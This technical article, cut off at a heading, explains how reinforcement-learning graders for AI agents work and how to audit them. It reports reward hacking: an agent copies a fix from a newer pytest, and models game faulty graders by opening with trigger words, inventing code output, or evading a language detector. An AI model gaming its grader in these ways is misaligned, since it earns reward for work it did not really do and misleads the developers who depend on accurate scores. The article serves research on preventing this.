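# Choosing and combining graders for reinforcement learning of AI agents: tests, rule checks, visual grading and rubric judging

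## What graders do in reinforcement learning for agents

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a procedure gives the attempt a numerical score, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It writes some text, calls a tool such as a command line, web browser or spreadsheet program, reads the result, and repeats until it finishes or runs out of turns. Earlier reinforcement learning for language models mostly scored a single reply to a single prompt. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "agentic reinforcement learning" for the newer setting, in which the model takes many steps, sees only part of its environment and changes that environment as it goes.

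The grader is the procedure that produces the score. It may be a test suite, a few lines of code that compare two strings, or another language model with a list of criteria. Training strengthens whatever behaviour the grader scores highly, whether or not the developer intended it, so what an agent learns depends largely on its grader.

### The training loop

The training program draws a task, such as a bug report and the code it refers to, and makes several copies of the starting environment. The model attempts the task once in each copy. A complete attempt, including all the agent's messages, tool calls and results, is called a rollout (many papers write "trajectory"), and the rollouts of the same task form a group. Each rollout needs its own copy because agents edit files and change databases. Wolfe points out in *Agentic RL* that errors in one attempt could otherwise disrupt the others.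 The grader gives every rollout a reward, often a number between 0 and 1. The program converts the rewards into advantages, adjusts the model's parameters, and draws new tasks.

Training can produce work faster than people can read it. In the run that Xiaomi describes in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), each update used 16 rollouts, or attempts, at each of 1,568 tasks. That is about 25,000 attempts, each roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). Grading took 12.7% of the computing for the larger of Xiaomi's two models.

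A reward of 1 means little on a task that the model always solves and a good deal on one that it nearly always fails. The advantage captures the difference by measuring how much better a rollout scored than its group's average. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the most common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO. For a group of *G* rollouts with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the advantage of rollout *i* is

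$$A_i = r_i - \bar r \qquad \text{or} \qquad A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. GRPO as first published divides by $\sigma$; several later variants leave the division out. The update then raises the probability of the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in those with a negative one, more strongly the larger the advantage.

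Suppose two of four rollouts pass, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5, so each passing rollout has an advantage of +0.5 and each failing one has −0.5. The standard deviation is also 0.5, so dividing by it turns these values into +1 and −1. If only one rollout passes, the mean falls to 0.25, and the advantages are +0.75 for the pass and −0.25 for each failure, or about +1.73 and −0.58 after division. If all four pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. This is common. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated from the solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems that 44% of groups of eight would either all pass or all fail. Xiaomi's training program discards such groups.

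Dividing by the standard deviation affects some graders more than others. According to *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), the division gives extra weight to tasks that are nearly always solved or nearly always failed, because their rewards vary least. With pass/fail rewards this effect is limited. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) puts the standard deviation of a mixed group of up to 16 rollouts between 0.24 and 0.5, so the division can favour one group over another by a factor of about two. Finely graded scores can have a much smaller standard deviation, so the effect can be larger. Suppose a judge gives four nearly identical memos 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. Subtracting the mean leaves advantages of ±0.05, but dividing raises them to ±1, the same as if two attempts had passed and two had failed. If the 0.1 difference was grading noise, the model learns from it as strongly as it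 would from a real difference between success and failure. *Rufus-Air* (2026) dropped the division for this reason. In a paired comparison that changed nothing else, the version without it scored 55.8 to 64.8 on held-out tasks, against 49.7 to 58.7 with it. This is only one comparison in one training stage, though the arithmetic behind it is general.

Some developers train a second model, a critic, to estimate how well a rollout should have gone, instead of comparing rollouts in a group. The grader's job is the same under either method. Wolfe cites the language model GLM-5.2, whose developers switched to a critic because very long rollouts broke into varying numbers of pieces that were no longer easy to compare.

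### Four kinds of grader

Graders differ most usefully in the evidence they inspect.

An executable test checks how a program behaves. Suppose an agent has to fix a calendar application that crashes on 29 February. The grader runs a test that opens the calendar on that date in the edited code, then runs the older tests to check whether the fix broke anything else. Because the grader does not evaluate the code itself, an ugly patch earns the same reward as an elegant one if both behave correctly.

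A rule check compares a final answer, a file or a stored state with a fixed condition, without using a model's judgement. For example, suppose a web shop customer wants the blue jacket in her order changed for a green one. When the agent stops, the grader checks in the shop's database that the order now contains the green jacket in the same size and that the delivery address is unchanged. In a logic puzzle where six guests must sit round a table with certain pairs kept apart, the grader checks the agent's final seating against each clue. The simplest rule checks only compare text. OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide to the graders in the company's evaluation and fine-tuning services, describes a string check that returns 1 if the answer matches a reference and 0 if it does not.

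In visual grading, the grader examines an image of the rendered work. For example, an agent might build a spreadsheet that forecasts a company's cash over three years. Every figure may be right while the chart labels overlap so badly that nobody can read them, and an image of the page would show this. If there is a target image, the grader can measure similarity pixel by pixel, as *MiMo-V2.6* does for tasks where the agent must reproduce a given design. Otherwise, a model that accepts images as input has to judge the work.

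Rubric-based judging covers the rest of the memo. A rubric is a list of written criteria for one task. A judge model, which is a language model with or without vision, checks the work against these criteria. The developer may also give the judge the record of how the agent produced the work. For the loan memo, the criteria might be that the closing balance agrees with the spreadsheet (weight 5), that the memo names the month when cash is lowest (weight 3), and that the recommendation follows from the forecast (weight 2). A memo that meets the first and last criteria earns 7 points out of 10, a reward of 0.7.

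A domain can use more than one kind of grader. In a spreadsheet task, a rule check can confirm one cell while a judge model grades the prose. Xiaomi divides the grading of its professional tasks similarly, using code to check database values and file formats and a judge model to grade open-ended content.

### Wrong verdicts and exploited ones

All four kinds of grader make false passes, where they accept a wrong or incomplete attempt, and false fails, where they reject a correct one. Papers often call these false positives and false negatives. For example, the agent might repair the calendar by making it skip 29 February, and a test that only checks for crashes would pass it. As an example of a false fail, OpenAI describes a grader that requires an exact match on the arguments of a tool call, which penalises an agent for submitting 1 where the reference has 1.0, or for abbreviating the name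 of a state. A grader for a seating puzzle with two valid solutions would also reject a correct answer if it had only the other solution on file. False passes tend to reinforce bad work and false fails tend to discourage good work, and the effect on learning depends on how often each occurs.

Reward hacking means obtaining a high reward without doing what the task intended. In one of Xiaomi's cases, an agent had to fix a bug in an old version of pytest, a widely used Python testing tool. Instead of working out the fix, it installed a newer release that already contained it and read the source. A patch copied this way may work, so the test did not necessarily give a false pass in the narrow sense, but the agent skipped the debugging that the task was meant to teach. False passes can also happen purely by accident, but once a rollout has earned a reward through a gap in the grader, the training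 update makes the same route more likely in later rollouts.

### Scoring alone or side by side

Pointwise grading scores each rollout alone, while groupwise grading compares the rollouts in a group and rewards the better ones. These terms describe only the grader; the advantage formula compares rewards within the group in either case.

Groupwise grading is useful when many attempts are acceptable but some are clearly better. If all sixteen versions of a web page load correctly and follow the instructions, a pointwise pass/fail grader gives them all the same reward, so the agent learns nothing from them. A judge that compares the pages side by side can still pick out the stronger designs, but it also rewards the best page when all sixteen are poor. Xiaomi uses both methods for open-ended design tasks, first refining pointwise rubrics for whether the page runs, follows the request and keeps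 its layout intact, and adding groupwise comparison of the rendered pages once those rubrics are stable.

### Grading the outcome and grading the process

Outcome grading scores the agent's final result, such as a repaired program, a changed order or a finished memo, while process grading scores the steps the agent took to get there. Under plain outcome grading, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so an agent that deletes a configuration file by mistake, restores it ten steps later and then fixes the bug gets as much credit for the deletion as for the fix. Zhang and colleagues call tracing success or failure to a particular tool call a critical and largely unsolved problem for long tasks.

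A process grader may read the entire record of a rollout and return one number for it, or it may reward individual steps. Xiaomi's grader takes the first approach on some coding tasks, giving a score for behaviour, such as gathering evidence and checking the effects of a change, and a separate score for the quality of the solution. The training program multiplies both by the test result, so a rollout that fails the tests earns nothing. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes a step-by-step version of GRPO in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards of the steps that follow it. Xiaomi also applies a narrower step-level rule to malformed tool calls, giving the tokens at fault no credit in a successful rollout and an extra penalty in an unsuccessful one.

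More detailed grading does not always help. Wolfe describes an experiment with ToRL, a method for training models to solve mathematics problems by writing code. Its developers tried deducting half a point for code that would not run, but the model did no better than with a reward for the final answer alone. They suspected that the penalty made the model too cautious about writing code. Most of their runs allowed one piece of code per problem, so the result is weak evidence about rollouts with hundreds of steps. It is still a reason to test whether a process reward helps rather than assume that it does.

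### From checked answers to professional work

Much of this grading was first developed for mathematics and programming problems, where answers are easy to check. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes using rules and test cases where they could verify an answer, and a trained reward model, which outputs a score for a piece of text, for questions such as creative writing. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-R1-Zero was rewarded only for correct answers and proper formatting, and its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek did not use reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit them during large-scale training, but it acknowledged that reliable rewards were hard to build for writing. It also did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, because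 evaluation took too long. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that other groups also generally preferred rule-based outcome rewards, which *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) notes are also called "verifiable rewards".

That preference left out most office work, since no rule can check whether a memo's recommendation follows from its forecast. Developers have increasingly turned to model judges for such tasks. OpenAI's guide, whose list of permitted judges includes models from April 2025, recommends using a language model as judge for tasks that code can't grade adequately (the company is now withdrawing the service). By October 2026 Xiaomi was training agents in thousands of simulated workplaces, with documents, databases and imitation business software, and grading the results by yes-or-no rubric items. DeepSeek's reward model for helpfulness gave one overall preference score, but a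 judge using a rubric gives a verdict on each criterion, so a developer can inspect and correct the criteria one at a time. DeepSeek's original worry about exploitation still applies to rubrics, and Xiaomi's developers wrote fake solutions that looked correct without solving the task to test whether their graders would accept them.

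## Measuring a grader's errors before training on it

Fake solutions like the ones Xiaomi's developers wrote can reveal a gap in a grader, but they can't show how often it errs on a model's real work, because the developers choose them to be difficult. Measuring that error rate requires a sample of real rollouts, each judged by both the grader and people who know the subject.

### Labelling a sample of rollouts

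The rollouts should come from a weak model, the model about to be trained, and a stronger one. A weak model's failures are often obvious, such as an empty file or a program that crashes, and a grader that catches all of them may still accept the more plausible mistakes of a better model. The tasks should vary in difficulty too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of grader errors, cites a grader that rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of its problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter, a difference that a single average would hide.

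Experts then label each rollout correct or wrong without seeing the grader's verdict, which could sway them. Two experts should independently label some of the same rollouts. If they disagree on 10% of those, their labels are too unreliable to distinguish a grader with a 2% error rate from one with 5%.

The comparison gives two rates. The false-pass rate *a* is the share of wrong rollouts that the grader accepts, and the false-fail rate *b* is the share of correct rollouts that it rejects. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that match the experts', is a poor substitute for these rates when most of the work is good. Suppose the experts label 200 rollouts of spreadsheet tasks and find 180 correct and 20 wrong, and three invented graders perform as follows.

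| Grader | Correct work accepted | Wrong work rejected | Accuracy | *a* | *b* | Kappa | F1 on failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 180 of 180 | 0 of 20 | 90% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lenient | 178 of 180 | 6 of 20 | 92% | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Strict | 162 of 180 | 16 of 20 | 89% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

The strict grader is the only one that catches most of the bad work, but it has the lowest accuracy, one percentage point below that of a grader that accepts everything.

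Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the grader and the experts kept their overall pass rates but their verdicts were independent. The strict grader passes 83% of rollouts and the experts pass 90%, so $p_e$ = 0.83 × 0.90 + 0.17 × 0.10 = 0.764, and kappa is (0.89 − 0.764) / (1 − 0.764), or 0.53. F1 on the failing class is the harmonic mean of the share of the grader's rejections that are justified (16 of 34) and the share of wrong rollouts that it rejects (16 of 20), which is 0.59.

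Kappa and F1 both depend on how much of the sample is correct. If the strict grader kept the same *a* and *b* on a sample that was half correct, its kappa would rise to 0.70 and its F1 to 0.84. The two metrics are therefore useful for comparing graders only when the graders are tested on the same sample. Predicting how a grader will affect training requires *a* and *b* themselves.

### What the two rates do to the reward

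Let *p* be the model's true success rate on a task. With a pass/fail reward, a correct rollout earns 1 with probability 1 − *b* and a wrong one earns 1 with probability *a*. The expected reward is therefore

$$p(1-b) + (1-p)a = a + (1-a-b)\,p$$

and a correct rollout's expected lead over a wrong one is (1 − *b*) − *a*, or 1 − *a* − *b*. Statisticians call this quantity Youden's index, *J*. It is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information, and negative for one that favours wrong work. The constant *a* at the front disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average, so the lead is what drives learning. If the training program also divides by the standard deviation σ of the rewards, the expected lead becomes *J*/σ, as Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive.

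Gupta and Joshi report error rates for two real graders on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. A rule checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its *J* is about 0.90. A language model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, so its *J* is about 0.50.

A grader with *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.20 has a *J* of 0.75, but the share of rewarded attempts that are correct depends heavily on the task. The last column of this table swaps the two error rates, which leaves *J* unchanged.

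| True success rate *p* | Average reward (*a* = 0.05, *b* = 0.20) | Rewarded rollouts that are correct | The same share with *a* = 0.20, *b* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.425 | 94% | 83% |
| 0.10 | 0.125 | 64% | 35% |
| 0.02 | 0.065 | 25% | 9% |

If a grader passes 5% of wrong attempts, those false passes barely matter on a task that the model solves half the time. On a task that the model solves 2% of the time, there are 49 wrong attempts for every correct one. The grader passes about 2.5 of those 49, so about 70% of the rewarded rollouts are wrong. False passes therefore do the most harm on hard tasks, which are also the ones a developer most wants the model to learn from.

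The expected lead is still 0.75 on the hard task, so training still favours correct work on average, but each update uses only a small group of rollouts. In a group of eight at *p* = 0.02, the grader accepts at least one correct rollout about 12% of the time. About 29% of groups contain no correct rollout and at least one false pass. If a group's only pass is false, that rollout gets an advantage of +0.875, or +2.65 after division by the standard deviation, and training reinforces it as if it were a rare correct solution. Over thousands of groups, these errors may cancel out or add up, depending on what the false passes have in common.

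### Random and systematic errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if, given the true verdict, it doesn't depend on the task or the output. A judge that gives the same memo different verdicts on different readings errs partly at random. A systematic error depends on some feature of the task or the output. For example, a rule check that rejects every date written day-first makes systematic false fails, and a judge that accepts any memo with a confident summary makes systematic false passes.

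Random errors mainly slow learning. The model cannot learn to cause them, because nothing it writes changes their probability, and random false passes reinforce unrelated behaviours whose effects tend to cancel out. Systematic false passes reinforce the same feature each time. As the model produces that feature more often, the false-pass rate rises, so the rate measured before training becomes an underestimate.

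A model can't always exploit a grader's systematic errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a training run on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems whose original tests accept some wrong programs. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on held-out problems hardly changed, and false passes did not increase over 800 steps. The model apparently found no exploit that worked across tasks.

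### Experiments with random errors

Rad and colleagues directly tested the prediction about *J*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems with groups of eight, and randomly flipped the test verdicts at chosen rates. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 updates. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on its first attempt.

| *a* | *b* | *J* | Solved after training |
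|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The model improved when *J* was positive, barely changed when it was zero and collapsed when it was slightly negative. At the same *J* of 0.3, false passes did more harm than false fails. Rad and colleagues conclude that a positive *J* affects how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. Their equations support this, but the runs with noisy graders were still behind when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues say they take no position on where those runs would eventually end up. If training includes a KL penalty, a common term that keeps the model close to its starting point, then under their equations a noisier grader leads to a lower endpoint, however long training lasts.

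Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found more tolerance for grader errors. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP problems, and each group of rollouts had a set probability of having all its test results inverted. The clean run scored 0.890 on 90 validation problems. Runs with up to 20% of groups inverted scored within a point of that, and the run at 30% scored two points lower, but performance dropped substantially at 40% and above. These results don't fully support the title, because at 20% noise the 95% interval for the difference from the clean run extends from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

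Inverting whole groups is also an unusually mild kind of noise. It turns every advantage in the group into its negative, so if it happens with probability *f*, the average update is 1 − 2*f* times the clean one and still points the right way as long as *f* is below one half. If all eight rollouts in a group are correct, inverting all of them changes nothing, because the advantages are zero either way, but flipping one makes the advantages nonzero. When Plesner and colleagues flipped individual rollouts at a rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864, against 0.891 for whole groups at the same rate and 0.900 for clean training. Flipping individual test results gave 0.854. They ran only two seeds for each of these, but the order is what the arithmetic predicts. In practice, graders misjudge single rollouts more often than they invert whole groups.

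They also replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a best score of 0.871, and training with a 4-billion-parameter judge reached 0.704. Each score comes from one run, and the judges differ in the kinds of errors they make as well as the number, so the gap can't be attributed to the error rate alone.

An error rate that is safe for one model and one set of training settings may not be safe for another. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.02% on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, against 75.85% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, another open model of similar size, collapsed with 30% flipped, although *J* was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. In another experiment covered in that review, El Mansouri and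 colleagues flipped rewards at random, and scores fell by 0.2 to 30.7 points. They used a KL penalty but left out clipping, which usually limits how far one update can move the model. When they restored clipping in a short test, the noisy run gained about 6 points.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows *a* and *b*, it is possible to undo their average effect. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, replace the reward *r* with

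$$\hat r = \frac{r-a}{1-a-b}$$

With *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.20, a pass becomes a reward of 1.27 and a fail becomes −0.07, so correct rollouts average exactly 1 and wrong ones exactly 0. The formula shifts and scales all rewards equally, so the usual group normalisation would cancel it. Cai and colleagues apply it without dividing by the group's standard deviation. They also offer a version that needs only *b*, which weights accepted rollouts by *b* and rejected ones by *b* − 1.

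They tested both on a grader whose errors depended on format. It accepted 20% of wrong answers, and it rejected 5% of correct ones in safe formats and 45% in risky ones. Training on the uncorrected rewards lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average across six mathematics benchmarks from 20.3% to 17.6%, even though *J* was at least 0.35 throughout. The corrected runs raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. In a separate check, training on noisy rewards harmed Llama-3.2-3B well outside mathematics. Its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9%, while a run with clean rewards stayed at 73.9%.

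With real graders the gains were much smaller. On four small models, the version that needs only *b* added 1.4 to 2.4 points over a plain rule checker. Using a language model as the only judge did worse than the rule checker on all four, and it left Llama-3.2-3B at 8.7%, below the 12.6% it scored before training. Egashira and colleagues describe the correction as effectively a change in learning rate, so some of the benefit may come from tuning rather than from better information about which answers are right.

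Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute the optimistic results. They object that earlier work either used "noisy" data containing many correct labels or flipped verdicts at random, whereas the rule checkers used in practice are deterministic and repeat the same mistake every time. They trained on wrong reference answers taken from the model's own errors. Gupta and Joshi report that this lowered the average score on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points with 10% of labels wrong and by 9.8 points with all of them wrong. The *b*-only correction failed on these labels even when given the true error rates. Labels were also easy to get wrong when building the data, since 16.4% of the answers collected as wrong turned out to be right.

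Zhu and Kang's result contradicts that of Plesner and colleagues less directly than the titles suggest. Plesner and colleagues drew fresh errors each time the model met a problem, so a problem graded wrongly in one pass could be graded correctly in the next. A wrong reference answer causes the same grading error on every pass. An auditor can tell which kind of error a grader makes by running it several times on the same rollouts. Errors that change between runs are closer to those Plesner and colleagues studied, and errors that persist are closer to those caused by a wrong reference answer.

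A good benchmark score after training is weak evidence that the grader was sound. In one experiment covered in Gupta and Joshi's review, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Other model families gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but the model may have already seen the test problems, since it could complete 54.6% of them from the first 60% of their text. Of the 46 studies in the review that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family.

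### Experiments with systematic errors

Egashira and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison of the two kinds of error. Their task was adding and subtracting decimal numbers, so a program could always compute the true answer while a deliberately faulty grader set the reward. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B for up to 500 steps and chose the difficulty so that both models started at about 20% correct and reached 90% with a perfect grader.

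Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final score, and systematic false fails had similar effects. When the grader rejected correct answers that used a common mathematical format, the models stopped using the format and then improved normally. Even a grader that rejected every answer in English only caused a longer delay. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo padded its answers with repeated English words until the language detector misclassified them. Both recovered because they had another way to express a correct answer. If a grader rejects every answer in a whole subject area, the model cannot avoid the rejection by changing how it writes its answers, so it learns nothing in that area.

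Systematic false passes did lasting damage. One faulty grader accepted any answer close enough to the right one. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly everything, so almost all rollouts earned the same reward and progress stopped. Another accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it but still did most of the arithmetic. Gupta and Joshi report that its score levelled off at 64.3%, against 85.6% for clean training. When the word was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code and then invent the output, and its score fell to 0.6%.

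To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues measured each trigger's conditional advantage, the average advantage that rollouts containing the trigger would have had under a perfect grader. A common trigger that tends to accompany wrong work leads to collapse, because rewarding the trigger also rewards the wrong work. If a common trigger tends to accompany correct work, the score usually levels off. Rare triggers mostly disappear when they accompany wrong work, but they can spread along with correct work.

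The overall error rate did not predict any of this. In another test, the grader accepted near misses only on one side of the true answer. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted and lowered its initial false-pass rate, but the models ended up worse than with the full range, apparently because the reward pushed them to overestimate or underestimate. Occasionally using a perfect grader helped. With one every tenth step, training that would have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing collapse required one every second step, and in most cases the model kept producing the trigger.

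These are short arithmetic problems with planted faults, very different from an agent editing files for hours. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies on errors in agentic graders. The mechanism doesn't depend on arithmetic, though, and an auditor can use it to do more than count errors. For each false pass, the auditor should ask what feature of the work might have caused it, then check how common that feature is among all rollouts and whether rollouts with it are correct more or less often than the rest.

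### How many rollouts to audit

A grader may still have a meaningful error rate even if a small audit finds no errors. If the true rate is *x*, the chance of seeing no error in *n* independent checks is (1 − *x*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *x* gives the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate, which is roughly 3/*n*. If an audit of 60 accepted rollouts finds no false passes, the limit is about 5%. Lowering it to 2% takes about 150 checks with no errors, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300. A single false pass among the 60 raises the limit to 7.7%.

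That limit applies to the share of accepted rollouts that are wrong, which can be very different from *a*, the share of wrong rollouts that the grader accepts. Suppose the grader accepts 10% of all rollouts on a set of hard tasks, and at most 5% of those are wrong. Then false passes make up at most 0.5% of all rollouts. Roughly nine rollouts in ten are wrong, so *a* is at most about 0.6%. Auditing accepted rollouts is therefore an efficient way to check for false passes on hard tasks. Easy tasks may produce so few wrong rollouts that the auditor has to collect more from a weaker model.

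False-fail rates are usually larger, so the sample size depends on how precise the estimate needs to be. If a grader rejects 20 of 100 correct rollouts, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points, and halving it takes 400 correct rollouts.

All these figures assume independent checks, but checks on rollouts of the same task are not independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a rule checker's failures on eight rollouts of the same problem, though shared difficulty may explain part of it. At that correlation, 80 rollouts from ten tasks provide about as much information as 17 rollouts from separate tasks. Auditing one rollout from each of many tasks is therefore better than auditing many rollouts from a few tasks.

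No practical audit will catch every rare fault. A behaviour that appears in 1% of rollouts has a 55% chance of being absent from a random sample of 60. In a training run like Xiaomi's, with about 25,000 attempts per update, it would appear about 250 times in the first update. Developers therefore also need to deliberately try to fool the grader, to look for faults that random sampling would probably miss.

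### Repeating the audit as the model changes

An audit measures a grader's errors on the work of particular models at a particular time, and training changes that work. In the experiment with near misses, the false-pass rate approached 100% within about 50 steps, although the grader had not changed. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that had no reference answers and caught 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% of those from stronger ones. They also describe a training run in which a weak judge graded medical answers against rubrics. During the run, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet rose from 39% to 65%.

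Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. Those two measurements are far apart in a long run, and another after the first few dozen updates would catch the kind of rapid change that Egashira and colleagues saw. Rad and colleagues also advise estimating *J* early, because more computing won't help if it is zero or negative.

A small model can provide a running estimate of *b* between expert audits. Cai and colleagues have one recheck about 10% of the rule checker's rejections, then scale up the result. Suppose the checker accepts 300 of 1,000 rollouts and rejects 700. The model rechecks 70 of the rejected rollouts and judges 7 of them correct, which implies about 70 false fails in all. The estimate of *b* is then 70 / (70 + 300), or 19%. This assumes that all 300 accepted rollouts are correct and that the model is right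 about the 7, so experts should check some of its decisions. They should also keep sampling accepted rollouts, because rechecking rejections cannot reveal false passes.

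## Grading software tasks with executable tests

Developers of coding tasks can catch some grader errors before collecting any rollouts by running the tests on two programs they already have, one with a bug and one with the fix. Most public training sets include a task if its tests fail on the buggy program and pass on the fixed one, but many faulty tests meet this requirement.

### Turning a bug fix into a task

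Most such tasks start from a code change already made to a real project. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each task in SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, pairs an issue reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects with the code change that resolved it. Many training sets follow the same pattern.

Suppose a program for sharing expenses has a function that divides a bill, measured in cents:

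```python
def split(total, people):
    return [total // people] * people
```

A function splits a bill with the `//` operator, which discards the remainder, so €100 split among three people gives three shares of €33.33. A user reports the missing cent. According to the documentation, the shares should add up to the bill and be as equal as possible. A programmer fixes the function by handing out the leftover cents one at a time, starting with the first person.

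To turn this into a task, a developer takes a snapshot of the project from just before the fix and leaves out the later history, which contains the answer. The user's report becomes the task description. If a code change has no adequate report, Xiaomi has a language model write one from the change and tells it to leave out details that could reveal the solution. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* is a harder benchmark whose reference solutions average 107 lines across four files. For its tasks, experts add a list of requirements and sometimes the interface that new code must have.

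The developer also needs two sets of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the snapshot and pass once the fix is in place. In this example, one checks that when €100 is split among three people, the shares add up to €100. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix, so a failure means the agent has broken something else. These check that €90 split among three people still gives €30 each, and that splitting a bill among zero people still raises an error.

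Each rollout runs in a fresh container, an isolated environment with fixed versions of Python and every library the project uses. The agent sees the description and the project, including its older tests, but not the fail-to-pass tests. If it could read them, it could write a special case for €100 and three people and leave the function otherwise broken. When the agent finishes, the grader adds the fail-to-pass tests, runs them along with the older ones, and gives a reward of 1 only if every test passes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also withhold the program that runs the tests in *Arctic-SWE*, their study of training small coding agents, and restore it just before grading.

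The exact pass rule varies. R2E-Gym, a public training set, requires every test result to match a recorded outcome, even for tests recorded as failing, so a patch that made one of those tests pass would receive no reward.

### One test too weak, one too strict

Suppose the task's only fail-to-pass test is this:

```python
assert sum(split(10000, 3)) == 10000
```

An agent changes `split` so that it adds one cent to the first share whenever the bill doesn't divide evenly. That works for €100, but €200 split among three people leaves two cents over, so the shares still add up to only €199.99. The test doesn't cover €200, so the grader gives the incomplete fix full reward every time.

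The developer might replace that test with a more demanding one:

```python
assert split(20000, 3) == [6667, 6667, 6666]
```

This catches the half-finished fix, but it also rejects a function that returns 6666, 6667 and 6667. Those shares add up to €200 and are as equal as possible, which is all that the documentation specifies. The test requires the order that the original programmer's code happened to produce, so an agent that hands out the leftover cents starting with the last person instead of the first gets a false fail.

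A better test would check the documented properties over many bills and group sizes: the right number of shares, the right sum, and no two shares more than a cent apart. If the project did have a rule about who pays the extra cent, the test could stay strict and the developer should add the rule to the description. Liu and colleagues likewise rewrite the description when a test checks legitimate behaviour that users would see, and reject the task when the test checks only how the original programmer wrote the code.

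Both of the invented tests would pass the usual check, which requires a test to fail on the old code and pass on the original programmer's fix, known as the reference patch or gold patch. The check covers only those two versions of the code. Liu and colleagues ran it on 21,099 tasks from three public training sets, and 15.3% failed. The most common reason, which applied to 1,652 tasks, was that the reference patch did not pass the task's own tests.

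### Tests that change their verdict

A flaky test gives different results on the same code. Xiaomi runs both sets of tests before and after applying the reference patch, and keeps a task only if the results stay the same across eight reruns. This removes the flakiest tests but can miss those that fail only occasionally. A test that fails at random half the time has a 0.4% chance of passing eight times in a row. The chance is 43% for a test that fails 10% of the time and 92% for one that fails 1% of the time.

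A flaky test that fails correct code only 1% of the time still affects training. In a group of 16 correct rollouts, there is a 15% chance that the test fails at least one. If it fails exactly one, that rollout gets an advantage of −0.94 and the others get +0.06. These errors are mostly random, so they should mainly slow learning, unless the flakiness depends on the agent's work. For example, a tight time limit fails correct but slower programs more often.

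Eight reruns in quick succession also miss tests that depend on something outside the container. Terminal-Bench (2025), a benchmark of command-line tasks, originally included a task that involved downloading from YouTube. YouTube kept changing its protections against bots, so a solution that worked one day might fail the next. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes leaving out 16 of that benchmark's 500 tasks because they did not run reliably on Epoch's machines. Typical causes were tests that needed network access and project versions that clashed with the listed libraries. Checking tasks with the network switched off would expose the tests that need it.

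### Finding the stable errors

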